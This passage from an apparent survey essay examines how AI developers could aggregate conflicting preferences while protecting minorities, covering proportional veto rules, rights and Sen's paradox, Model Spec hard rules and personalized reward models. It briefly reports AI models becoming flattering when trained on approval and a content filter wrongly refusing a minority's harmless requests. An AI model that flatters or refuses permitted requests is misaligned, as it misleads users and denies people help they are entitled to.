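An option with no approvals is removed automatically. In the running example, the price of removing a reply that the whole group ranks last falls to a third of the number of people who approve of it. Seventy people approve of *a*, so removing it costs 23⅓ tokens, which the thirty can afford. If the smaller community had only 20 members, 80 people would approve of *a* and the price would be 26⅔ tokens.

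| Size of smaller community | Moulin's veto core | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | b | b | b |
| 30 | a | a and b | b |
| 20 | a | a and b | a and b |

Each cell lists the replies that survive. Under both of the newer rules b always does, because everyone approves of it.

Dong and colleagues prove that under the weighted rule, a group of $s$ people in a population of $n$, up to half the population, can veto a fraction $s/(n-s)$ of the options. A group of 5% can exclude 5.3% of the options, slightly more than its share of the population, while a group of 30% can exclude 43%. They also prove that every option the rule accepts has the approval of at least half the population.

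Doubling everyone's tokens under the unweighted rule would achieve the same approval threshold, but it would also double the power of the smallest groups. Another defect is that an option can gain consent because one more person objects to it. If the new person disapproves of the option but doesn't share the blocking group's other views, the group becomes a smaller fraction of the population and may lose its block. A search for such cases found them in 56 of 60 tests on kidney allocation. They can't happen under the weighted rule, because the new objector doesn't add to the option's approvals.

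Neither veto core accounts for the third reason for exclusion, that a decisively better option exists. With a smaller community of 20, both cores accept option a even though everyone approves of option b. Dong and colleagues therefore add a final step that compares the surviving options in pairs. A person supports one option over another if they approve of only that one, or if they disapprove of both and prefer it. The options that remain are those that can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If any option has unanimous approval, only unanimously approved options remain.

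In the running example, this step leaves only b, even if the smaller community has a single member. It can protect very small minorities better than the veto can, if someone has found an option everyone accepts.

### What the rules accepted in five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 1,048 cases. Of these, 319 came from CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of public judgments of AI replies. Each CoVal case had four replies, and people could mark any of them as unacceptable. In the 60 cases about kidney donation, 301 people's stated priorities determined which of 100 invented patients they would accept as recipients. The Moral Machine cases treated 137 countries as voters on 100 randomly generated policies for self-driving cars. The remaining cases came from surveys about nine political elections and from simulated voters.

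The table shows the number of cases in which a rule accepted at least one option that it arguably shouldn't have. An option is "blockable" if a group could have excluded it under the disapproval veto core.

| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold: accepted a blockable option | Disapproval veto core: accepted an option under half approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated voters | 600 | 115 | 347 |
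| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted veto core made neither mistake in any case, but the theorems guarantee this, so it isn't evidence in the rule's favour. However, the rule accepted about as many options as the majority threshold did, so it didn't avoid mistakes simply by rejecting nearly everything. The majority threshold overrode a minority in 16% of the CoVal cases and 62% of the kidney cases, so the conflict between majority approval and a proportional veto also occurs outside invented examples. The disapproval veto core on its own looks unusable for most purposes, since it accepted a candidate with only 4% approval in the typical election survey.

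In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one reply was approved by everyone. In 132 of these, the weighted rule also accepted a reply that somebody had rejected. The final step removed all such replies.

The CoVal results provide little evidence about small minorities. The full dataset averages about 17 participants per prompt. With 17 raters and four replies, blocking a reply takes five people under the disapproval veto core, or four under the weighted rule if everyone else approves of the reply. One or two people from a small community could not have blocked a reply that the others accepted. The election surveys have a different weakness, because many voters ranked only their favourites. Dong and colleagues recommend also asking people about their least preferred options, which those who run most preference surveys have little reason to do.

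### Vetoing whole policies

A model can answer the same question in different ways, so a group may care more about how often the model gives a reply than about any single reply. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the proportional veto to whole policies. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A group can block a policy if all its members prefer a set of other policies to it and that set fills enough of the space, measured by volume instead of by counting options.

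In the running example, Moulin's original rule always selects a when a and c are the only options. If the options are all possible mixtures of a and c, the thirty can block any policy that selects a more than 70% of the time, and the seventy can block any that selects it less often. The only policy left selects a 70% of the time and c 30% of the time, the same split as random dictatorship.

With b available, the thirty can block every policy worth less than about 4.9 to them, and the seventy can block every policy worth less than about 7.5 to them. The whole population can also block any policy that is worse for everyone than some range of others. The remaining policies range from a mixture of 39% a and 61% b to a mixture of 94% b and 6% c. Both communities do better under any of these than under random dictatorship, which gives the seventy 7 and the thirty 3.

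Alamdari and colleagues find such a policy by letting each person in turn remove the part of the space they like least, up to an equal share of the total volume. If the thirty make all their cuts before the seventy, the result lies at the end of the range that favours the seventy, and vice versa.

The method uses only each person's ranking of policies, so it doesn't need to compare one person's score of 8 with another's. Doubling the thirty's values would not change what they can block. However, Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to scale the method beyond thousands of people, situations and actions, and a language model has far more possible replies than that.

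The paper's experiments, on scheduling inspections of five warehouses, did not test the veto core. The fairest results came from a different rule, which picks the policy that ranks as high as possible for everyone. The paper proves that some policy always beats at least 36.8% of the alternatives for every person. In a test with five people who each cared about a different warehouse, this rule scored 0.02 on an inequality index where 0 means perfect equality, compared with 0.44 for maximising the total and 0.29 for helping the worst-off first. Those two rules did badly partly because people reported their losses on different scales.

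*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses a related test for models that write text. A group can object if it could make all its members better off using only its proportional share of the probability. In a small simulation, no group could object to the policy that maximised Nash welfare, the product of people's values, however polarised the population was, but groups could easily improve on the policy that maximised total value.

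### Blocking statements that nobody has written yet

A language model can produce practically unlimited statements, so a group's share of the list has no obvious meaning. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each statement by the probability that a chosen source would produce it. A group of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than $70\% + \varepsilon$ of the source's output, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

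Suppose the source's statements are spread evenly between the larger community's position and the smaller one's, and each community prefers statements nearer to its own. The seventy people in the larger community can block everything more than 30% of the way towards the smaller community's position, and the thirty in the smaller community can block everything less than 30% of the way. Ignoring the tolerance, only the statement at exactly 30% survives. Under Moulin's rule with three fixed replies, a group just short of a third cannot block any of them, but with a full range of statements it moves the result in proportion to its size.

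The voting rule in the Habermas Machine doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular discussion. Chooi and colleagues propose a replacement that samples many statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes the remaining statement that person likes least, until only one statement is left.

The number of statements needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it can be very large. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. If people judged only two statements at a time, they would have to make about 58 million comparisons, so in practice a second model would have to predict most of them. A tolerance of 0.1 gives no guarantee to any group of 10% or less, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of statements. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

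In their experiments, which used ChatGPT to simulate people's preferences, small samples were enough to find statements that came close to meeting the standard. Common voting rules sometimes chose much worse statements. Compromise statements written by a language model also did well, but only if the model had suitable information about the population.

### Who writes the list

All of these rules measure a group's objection against a list of alternatives, so whoever writes the list can change who is able to block what. Suppose the developer adds a′, a light rewording of a that everyone ranks just below a. A minority of 40 can no longer block a under the disapproval veto core, because it now prefers only half of the list to a and needs to prefer more than 60%. It can still block a′, so its veto now removes the copy instead of a. A minority of 30 loses its block under the weighted rule in the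 same way.

Adding a copy of c instead has the opposite effect. The thirty then prefer three quarters of the list to a, so they can block a even under the disapproval veto core. Vetoes over whole policies are no less vulnerable to copying. With only a and c available, listing a twice cuts c's share of the answers from 30% to 16%.

Chooi and colleagues argue against voting rules that ignore near-copies, for example by merging them before anyone votes. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral ones as interchangeable, a rule that ignores copies reduces this to a contest between two statements, and a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win. If every statement counts, any group larger than 1% of the population can block the insult. They consider the large number of neutral statements useful information because it shows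 that the insult is a fringe choice.

This reply works if the source is fair, but a model trained mostly on the majority's judgments might write 90 versions of a for every version of c. The thirty would then have to use their veto to choose among versions of a. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source must be broadly acceptable to the people affected. They suggest a model not yet trained on human preferences, a model trained specially for the purpose, or one that answers from the perspective of randomly chosen members of the population. The last option at least ties the list to the population, but it also gives a small group few statements.

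A minority's blocking power also depends on the number of replies on the list. Under Moulin's rule or the disapproval veto core, a group needs more than a third of the population to exclude a reply when there are three, but just over 1% when there are 100. A developer could therefore weaken every small minority by offering fewer replies, without changing the voting rule.

### Misreporting, deadlock and the default

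Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views truthfully. Other people's lies can't easily remove a group's own block. Under the weighted rule, for example, the thirty can block a whatever the seventy report, because a can never have more than seventy approvals. But the majority can lie to block the compromise, b. Under the disapproval veto core, 34 of the seventy can do this by pretending to reject b and rank it last, which leaves only a. Under the weighted rule, 26 are enough, but the thirty still block a, so no reply is left. The thirty are too few to block b under the disapproval veto core, whatever they report. Under the weighted rule, they can block b with the same lie, but they then lose their block on a, which becomes the only reply left.

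Even when everyone is honest, a veto over single replies protects a minority from harm without securing it any benefit. If ten questions each split people seventy to thirty, the minority can exclude reply a every time under the weighted rule and still never get reply c. A proportional rule would give the minority its choice on about three of the ten. Like group-aware consensus, a veto can't make a model do something new unless somebody has proposed it and enough other people accept it.

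In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) extend the veto to complete rankings, where a group can keep the options it dislikes away from the top. In the running example, with a smaller community of 40, only the ranking b, a, c satisfies their basic version. They also prove that reversing everyone's ranking and the final ranking turns a stronger version, which covers sets of options, into a form of proportional representation. Keeping a group's most disliked options low and moving its favourites up are therefore mathematically the same task, but a developer who does one has not automatically done the other.

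A veto also gives good and bad objections equal force. Thirty people who reject every reply that treats women as equals have the same power as thirty people who object to an insult. A veto is less dangerous than giving a hateful group a share of the answers, because it can only remove replies, but it could still remove replies that another minority needs.

A rule that can exclude every option also needs a fallback for when it does. If b isn't available and the communities have 60 and 40 members, the weighted rule excludes both a and c. Long lists can produce a more extreme deadlock. Suppose a hundred people judge 101 replies. Each person rejects a different one of the first hundred and ranks it last, and everybody also rejects the final reply but ranks it second to last. Moulin's rule accepts only the final reply, which nobody approves of. The weighted rule excludes that one too, leaving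 no replies, although each of the other hundred has 99% approval. Dong and colleagues suggest that a developer who finds this excessive could give people less than a proportional veto.

If vetoes eliminate every option, the model still has to respond somehow when a user asks the question. If it gives the answer it would have given anyway, and its earlier training favoured the majority, the minority's veto achieves nothing. If it refuses, a group that prefers a refusal to the compromise has a reason to cause the deadlock. Developers could reduce both problems by including the default, meaning the model's response in a deadlock, among the options, so that people can compare it with the others and object to it too. They could also ask people or a language model to draft another compromise before the default takes effect.

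## Rights and limits fixed outside the vote

A group can veto a reply only if it has enough members, and it can veto a harmless reply as easily as a harmful one. A developer can instead rule out certain model behaviors in advance and combine people's preferences only over what is left. Such a limit protects one person as well as it protects thirty, and nobody has to win a vote to keep it.

The best reason to keep such limits out of the sum is that a sum lets enough small gains outweigh any harm. Suppose a reply reveals where thirty people worship in secret. Each of them loses 100 points, while everyone else who reads it is mildly entertained and gains 1 point. The reply raises total value once more than 3,000 other people read it. Weighting the harm ten times as heavily only raises that threshold to 30,000. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object similarly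 to training on one score that combines helpfulness with safety, because a high mark for helpfulness can cancel out a severe safety violation. They want developers to apply hard constraints on safety, legality and privacy before comparing replies on anything else.

Hard constraints can also block actions they should allow. A model that never reveals anyone's location would refuse to tell rescuers where a lost child is. A limit that nothing can outweigh therefore needs to be narrow.

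### When rights conflict with what everyone wants

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that even a very small set of rights can clash with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should not choose the other. In Sen's framework, each person has a protected domain $D_i$, a list of pairs of outcomes that differ only in something private to that person. If the pair $(x, y)$ is on person $i$'s list, then

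$$x \succ_i y \;\Rightarrow\; y \notin C(\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the preference profile and $C(\rho)$ is the set of outcomes that the rule may choose. The person's own preference is enough to rule out $y$, whatever everyone else wants.

Suppose two neighbours each have an AI assistant with a filter that hides criticism of religion, and each has the right to decide whether their own filter is on. One neighbour is devout and the other is a sceptic, and each cares more about the other's filter than about their own. The devout neighbour gets 1 point if their own filter is on and 2 if the sceptic's is on. The sceptic gets 1 point if their own filter is off and 2 if the devout neighbour's is off.

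| Devout neighbour's filter | Sceptic's filter | Value to the devout neighbour | Value to the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | 2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 3 |

The devout neighbour prefers to have their own filter on whatever the sceptic does, so their right rules out the last two rows, in which it is off. The sceptic's right rules out the two rows in which the sceptic's filter is on. That leaves only "on, off", but both neighbours prefer "off, on", so the Pareto principle rules out "on, off" as well and no outcome remains.

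Sen proved that no rule can choose an outcome for every possible profile of preferences while obeying the Pareto principle and giving at least two people one protected pair each. The neighbours could avoid this conflict by agreeing to swap settings, but each would gain by cheating, and enforcing the deal would mean checking what each of them reads at home. Sen later suggested weakening the Pareto principle instead, so that it counts only the preferences people want counted. For example, the devout neighbour might wish that the sceptic read less criticism of religion but not want that wish to decide the matter.

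Rights defined this way can even clash. In an example adapted from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, the devout neighbour wants the two filters to match and the sceptic wants them to differ, so each of the four combinations violates somebody's right. A common response is to define a right as control over one's own setting. Each neighbour then picks a setting, and the resulting combination stands, whatever it is.

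The clash with the Pareto principle matters less for a language model than it first appears, because among a million users, one person who dislikes the swap breaks the unanimity. In practice, rights will mostly conflict with what a majority wants or with what maximises average value, and rights exist to protect people from both.

### Does human feedback inherit the paradox?

Mishra applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, together with an older one by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any profile of rankings into one collective ranking and meets four conditions:

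- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- The collective ranking never runs in a circle.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. An example that Mishra uses to compare voting rules also shows the difficulty. Thirty per cent of people rank three options in the order x, y, z; 45% rank them y, z, x; and 25% rank them z, x, y. Counting first choices puts y ahead of x by 45 to 30. If z drops out, its supporters move to x, which then beats y by 55 to 45, so the order of x and y depends on whether z is an option. Comparing the options in pairs avoids this, but the majorities form a cycle in which 55% prefer x to y, 75% prefer y to z and 70% prefer z to x.

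Mishra's conclusion that no voting rule lets a developer train a model while respecting democratic norms is too strong. A developer can drop one of the four conditions in Arrow's theorem, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and still treat everyone equally, as the Borda rule does. The theorem also assumes that only rankings are available. If people's ratings are comparable, ranking options by their average rating meets all four conditions. In any case, none of the four conditions protects a minority. Mishra's advice that each company publish its voting rule is sounder, because the choice of rule can change the resulting model.

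Sen's argument is more relevant to minorities, but Mishra's example of it does not work as printed. Two annotators judge three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. If A has the right to decide between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3, then A rules out 1 and B rules out 3. Statement 2 survives because B ranks it first, so the two can't unanimously prefer anything to it. A contradiction would require B to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. This error does not affect Sen's theorem. But a model's output about a party reaches the whole public and is hardly private to either annotator, so it is not clear that either should have a right over it.

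Mishra infers from Sen's theorem that any model trained on human feedback "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", and recommends narrower models for particular groups. But the theorem shows only that some preference profiles produce a conflict, and the inference also assumes that everyone must get the same answer. If a model can answer people differently, an outcome is a list of answers, one per user, and each user can control their own entry. In the running example, everyone then gets their favourite reply and no right is violated.

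The conflict returns if people care about the answers that others receive, as the two neighbours do, or if one person's answer affects somebody else. It also returns if the model can't do what users ask. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model asked to take a perspective may change its answer but still not represent that perspective faithfully. Apart from these cases, Mishra's conclusion applies to a model that gives everybody the same answer, not to one that people can steer.

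### The limits developers set now

OpenAI divides its Model Spec into hard rules, which people outside the company cannot change, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the hard rules as mostly prohibitions. They cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the order in which the model obeys OpenAI, developers and users. Defaults cover most other things. A user can change the tone by hinting, but must explicitly ask the model to depart from truthfulness or objectivity.

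OpenAI says the model should generally comply when a user asks it to "roast" them, despite a default against abuse. That seems right, since the user is waiving their own protection. A default that the user can waive gives much weaker protection to anyone else the reply affects.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. One change that concerns people outside the conversation is that users can now override the rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions, which used to be a hard rule. Mowshowitz reports an AI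 model's assessment that this makes no practical difference.

The company's "red lines" also stayed the same. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these are commitments about human safety and human rights, including a promise never to let the models facilitate genocide or persecution. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews an earlier version, which had rules on fairness and against hateful content aimed at protected groups. Protections like these guard a minority against the worst treatment, but they don't affect whether the thirty in the running example get reply a or reply c.

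For questions like that one, the October 2026 version relies on defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively and can take a particular perspective if someone explicitly asks, but not merely because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. This guards against stereotyping, but a member of the smaller community who wants c has to ask for it, because the model should not infer that preference from their name or past chats.

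The public can't change OpenAI's hard rules by voting. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send comments or take part in consultations such as its survey on collective alignment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version of the rulebook. A hostile majority therefore can't vote away a minority's protection, but the minority depends on OpenAI to keep it.

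Anthropic relies more on judgment than OpenAI does. Its first constitution, from 2023, drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its January 2026 constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and leaves most other decisions to the character and reasoning of its model, Claude. Claude is asked to act in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept. Users can adjust some defaults, and businesses that build on Claude can adjust more, but a business can't direct it to discriminate illegally against users. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast with OpenAI's rules of action has, if anything, widened. A model that uses judgment can deal with an unforeseen harm to a small group, but a written rule gives the group something to point to when the model gets it wrong.

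Either way, these protections work only to the extent that the model follows them. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts that contained conflicting values, disagreement between affected people or missing information. The models handled the difficulty properly in 13.7% of responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The prompts were a demonstration and not a sample of real use, but the results suggest that a model may not notice when a limit is relevant.

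### Who should decide where the limits lie

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a fixed floor that overrides people's actual preferences. A model would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's real problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. They argue that ratings work against all of these. People say they want accurate answers but reward agreement, so training on approval produces flattery. Above the floor, a model could adapt to different communities and to legitimate disagreements about values.

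The constraints are boundaries, so a model may not lie even when lying would help. If a law requires a model to leave something out, as European rules on delisting personal information do, Kazeev and Phan propose complying as narrowly as possible and disclosing the omission where that is legal. If a law requires false statements, they say the model can refuse to discuss the topic. If the law also forbids silence, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

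One objection is that this floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan answer that each part can be tested without relying on anyone's approval, for example by using forecasting scores for accuracy and how predictably institutions apply rules for lawfulness. This answer is convincing for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness, because a state can enforce a ban on a minority's worship with perfect predictability. They acknowledge that not every statute is just but treat unjust statutes as a separate problem, even though these are the main problem for a persecuted minority.

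Their floor would also protect minorities less than its strictness suggests. Requiring accuracy usefully stops a model from repeating false claims about a group's crime rate, but a reply could be true and contemptuous and still satisfy all three constraints. In the running example, a, b and c could all satisfy them too, so the developer would still need some other way to choose among them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) also rejects matching preferences as the goal, but proposes that the people affected negotiate the norms. An AI system would follow standards that suit its role, such as those for a general assistant, and that all the relevant parties could accept. In the running example, the two communities could agree on b. If b did not exist, the outcome would be the model's default, as when vetoes end in deadlock.

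Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. Two large communities could agree that the model should help both of them exclude a third. A defender of negotiation can reply that the third community is affected too, so an agreement without it doesn't count, and that the parties may insist only on terms that others couldn't reasonably reject. This is a good reply, but it brings back a fixed limit. Someone has to decide who is affected and what is reasonable before the negotiation starts, and the parties can't settle those questions by bargaining.

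In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a model to a judge. Judges start from rules and past cases. If these support several answers, they choose by considering justice or principle, and their decision becomes a precedent. A model likewise extends patterns in its training data, and developers add principles for cases the patterns do not settle. On this view, a limit such as "treat religions with equal respect" gets its meaning from the cases people apply it to. A religious majority and minority might agree that a model should not mock either community's dead, even if for different reasons.

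Past cases contain the majority's habits, which is a danger for a minority. Caputo draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that interpreting a practice means finding the principles that best justify it, and that some past decisions turn out to be mistakes by those principles. On this view, a court that has long protected the larger community's holidays can conclude that it should have been protecting the smaller one's too. But courts also hear the people affected and allow appeals, and a set of training examples provides for neither. Examples also settle little unless they are difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance for hard cases.

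### Preferences about other people's lives

All three approaches need some way to tell which of a minority's demands deserve protection. Dworkin offered one in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets to have or do, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He argued that if a government counts external preferences, a person's prospects depend partly on how much others respect that person, so an unpopular group loses even when nobody else needs what it wants.

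In a hypothetical vote on whether a model should help with preparations for the smaller community's festivals, the thirty members of that community value the help at 10 points each. The other seventy people would never ask for it, but each would get 5 points from knowing that the model refuses. Refusal wins by 350 to 300, but help wins by 300 to 0 if only personal preferences count, meaning preferences about the help people receive themselves.

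The same test restrains an intolerant minority. Suppose the thirty want the model to refuse to help with the larger community's festivals and value that refusal at 10 points each, while the seventy value the help at 4 each. Refusal wins by 300 to 280. Maximising average value protected the thirty in the original example because they felt strongly, but here it lets them impose their views on everyone else. If external preferences are not counted, help wins by 280 to 0.

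The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting an external preference isn't unfair, since each person's wishes still count once, and that ignoring some wishes treats their holders as less than equal. Dworkin replied that adding up preferences gets its moral authority from the idea that everyone matters equally, so it can't give weight to a wish that some people should matter less. This justifies excluding contemptuous preferences, but not all external ones. Most of the people who backed the public constitution's principle on access for people with disabilities were presumably not disabled themselves. Dworkin would have excluded even kind preferences like these, and a developer who did so would lose one of the main ways a majority helps a minority.

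An aggregation rule that uses only numbers cannot distinguish minority objections that deserve protection from those that don't. Suppose thirty people rate a reply 0 and seventy rate it 10. The reply might be a joke about the thirty people's dead relatives, or it might be tax advice for a woman who runs a business, which the thirty oppose because they think women shouldn't run businesses. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the rule has to treat them the same way. Asking how strongly people feel doesn't help, because the thirty may feel equally strongly in both cases. Asking for their reasons would help only if somebody then judged the reasons, and people who expected that would learn to describe every objection as a personal injury.

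A designer who separates people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about other people's lives can't claim to be neutral. They have to hold that people are equals, even though some of the people they consulted disagree. They also have to decide which kind of preference each one is, which is often unclear. A believer may say that a cartoon of their prophet damages their own religious life, while an atheist may say that the believer is trying to control what others draw. Parents' wishes about what a model teaches their children concern both the parents' lives and the children's.

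A model can reject an intolerant demand and still help the people who make it. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an intolerant sect has no grounds to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, but that others should restrict its freedom only if they reasonably believe their own security or liberty is in danger. By that standard, a model should help the sect's members with their prayers, diet and festivals, and explain their doctrine accurately to anyone who asks, but refuse to help them intimidate a former member. It should give their beliefs about other people no weight when deciding how to treat those people.

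### Limits that fall harder on some groups

A limit worded the same for everyone can still burden some people far more than others. A rule against helping anyone break the law has little effect on most users, but in a country that bans a minority's religion or sexual relationships, it could stop the model from helping members of that minority live ordinary lives. Kazeev and Phan would have models refuse to help with bribes, even where bribery is routine. That is defensible, but a poor applicant who can't get a permit without paying a bribe loses the model's help, while a rich one can pay a fixer. A requirement to be accurate also weighs most heavily on communities whose teachings include factual claims, for example about healing. The October 2026 Model Spec adds a default about following relevant social norms, which a larger community usually has more power to set.

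Errors in applying a limit can be just as uneven. Suppose a filter for hateful content also blocks people who quote insults in order to report or discuss them. The smaller community in the running example does this often because it is the usual target. If everyone makes the same number of harmless requests, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the larger community's and 10% of the smaller community's, the overall error rate is 3.7%. A developer might accept that rate, even though the thirty people in the smaller community would receive 81% of the wrongful refusals.

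A developer who knows who belongs to which group could detect this by measuring errors separately for each group, but correcting it is harder. If the filter lets through anyone who says they are quoting an insult, people who want to attack the community can make the same claim. The developer then has to choose between more wrongful refusals and more abuse, either of which would mostly harm the thirty. The developer therefore has good reason to ask them which they would prefer, even if the limit itself was never open to a vote.

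## Serving groups separately instead of combining their preferences

Most of the conflicts in the running example arise because all hundred people get the same reply. If a model instead gives reply a to the seventy and reply c to the thirty, everyone does better than with the compromise, b. A minority of three people, or even one, could get their favourite reply just as easily. The difficulty is learning what each person wants, especially when few others want the same thing.

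### Learning a person's preferences from a few comparisons

A developer could train a separate reward model for each user, but few users will compare enough replies to train one well. Many methods therefore learn a small set of shared components from everyone's comparisons and fit only a few weights for each person.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, treat replies as points in a space where a person prefers whichever reply is closer to their own ideal point. Each person's ideal point $a_i$ is a mixture of $K$ shared prototypes $p_k$:

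$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

To train the model, the developer starts with random prototypes and weights, predicts each person's choices from the distances, and adjusts the prototypes, the weights and the layout of the space to reduce the errors. For a new user, the developer keeps the prototypes and the space fixed and fits only that user's $K$ weights.

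*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) mixes reward functions instead of ideal points, so a person's score for a reply is a weighted average of a few shared scores. In the running example, suppose one reward function scores the replies as the seventy do and the other as the thirty do. Someone who weights the two equally would score a and c at 5 and b at 8. Comparing a with b and b with c would be enough to find the favourite reply of anyone whose scores are a weighted average of these two.

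This approach saves data, but it serves people poorly when the components leave out their preferences. Suppose five people want a fourth reply, d, which both components score at 0. Any weighted average of the two still scores b at 8, so none can put d first. More comparisons from those five people wouldn't help while the components stay fixed. A third component could represent them, but training favours components that reduce the total error, and five people contribute little to it.

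*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly separates shared features from a small set of weights for each person. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution for a new user from a few examples, then derives the weights from it. That could help people with unusual views, since the developer could tell from a wide distribution that the weights are very uncertain.

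### What personal weights add

These methods work well when researchers build the disagreement into the data. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave two groups of simulated users different tastes in colour filters for images. PAL predicted 95.2% of their choices, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward. On real people's choices between summaries, however, PAL was 59.7% accurate with five prototypes and 59.3% accurate with one.

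Chen and colleagues blame the way developers collect such data. Developers often give annotators strict instructions about what to prefer, and the team behind the summaries kept only workers who agreed with the researchers often enough. No method can recover minority views that the developer screened out when hiring.

Bose and colleagues reported a much larger benefit from LoRe, which predicted 71% of new users' choices in PRISM, ten percentage points more than a pooled reward model. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, report that an error in the released code affected LoRe's published accuracies. The code put brackets and quotation marks around rejected replies but not chosen ones, so a model could recognise the chosen reply by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about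 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model they started from.

Their own method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They tested it on 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users with only five comparisons, adding personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The method did detect strong individual preferences the researchers had planted in the data, but it could have missed weaker ones.

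An average over all users can also hide a benefit to a few of them. If 5% of users had gained 10 points each, overall accuracy would have risen by half a point, which the experiment would probably have detected. If only 1% had gained that much, the rise would have been a tenth of a point, which is within the margin of error.

### Users with rare preferences

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) measured accuracy separately for users with rare and common preferences in two datasets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support in the population. In DSP, it was three types of user, each making up 5% of the population. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly, with the minority first.

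| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority / majority | DSP, minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7 / 87.9 | 31.5 / 78.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3 / 86.7 | 30.9 / 77.2 |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0 / 88.8 | 33.7 / 78.2 |
| Personalized RLHF | 70.3 / 89.3 | 69.7 / 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 / 91.1 | 74.5 / 78.7 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 / 74.5 | 82.7 / 49.4 |

The second and third models infer a user's preferences from examples of their choices. Both did worse for the Personal-LLM minority than the pooled model did, and on DSP both did worse for the minority than guessing. Personalized RLHF, which learns a short numerical profile for each user, helped the minority far more than the majority. But its predictions were still 19 points less accurate for the Personal-LLM minority than for the majority.

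The last row shows that the minority's choices were not inherently hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues trained the Personalized RLHF model further on the minority's data alone, which made it more accurate for the minority but much less accurate for everyone else. PAFO is meant to make a single model accurate for both. The developer trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the score gap that the relevant group's specialist gives for each comparison. The finished model can be used without identifying the user's group, but the developer has to identify the groups during training, so a group that nobody noticed gets no specialist.

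*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods and found a similar pattern. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed this user, a separate reward model preserved the user's preferences, and Personalized RLHF preserved them only partly. Group preference optimisation adapted best to new users when given 30 to 300 comparisons, but it had the lowest minority accuracy of any method in Zhao and colleagues' Personal-LLM test. A developer who chose a method by its average performance could therefore pick one that serves minorities badly.

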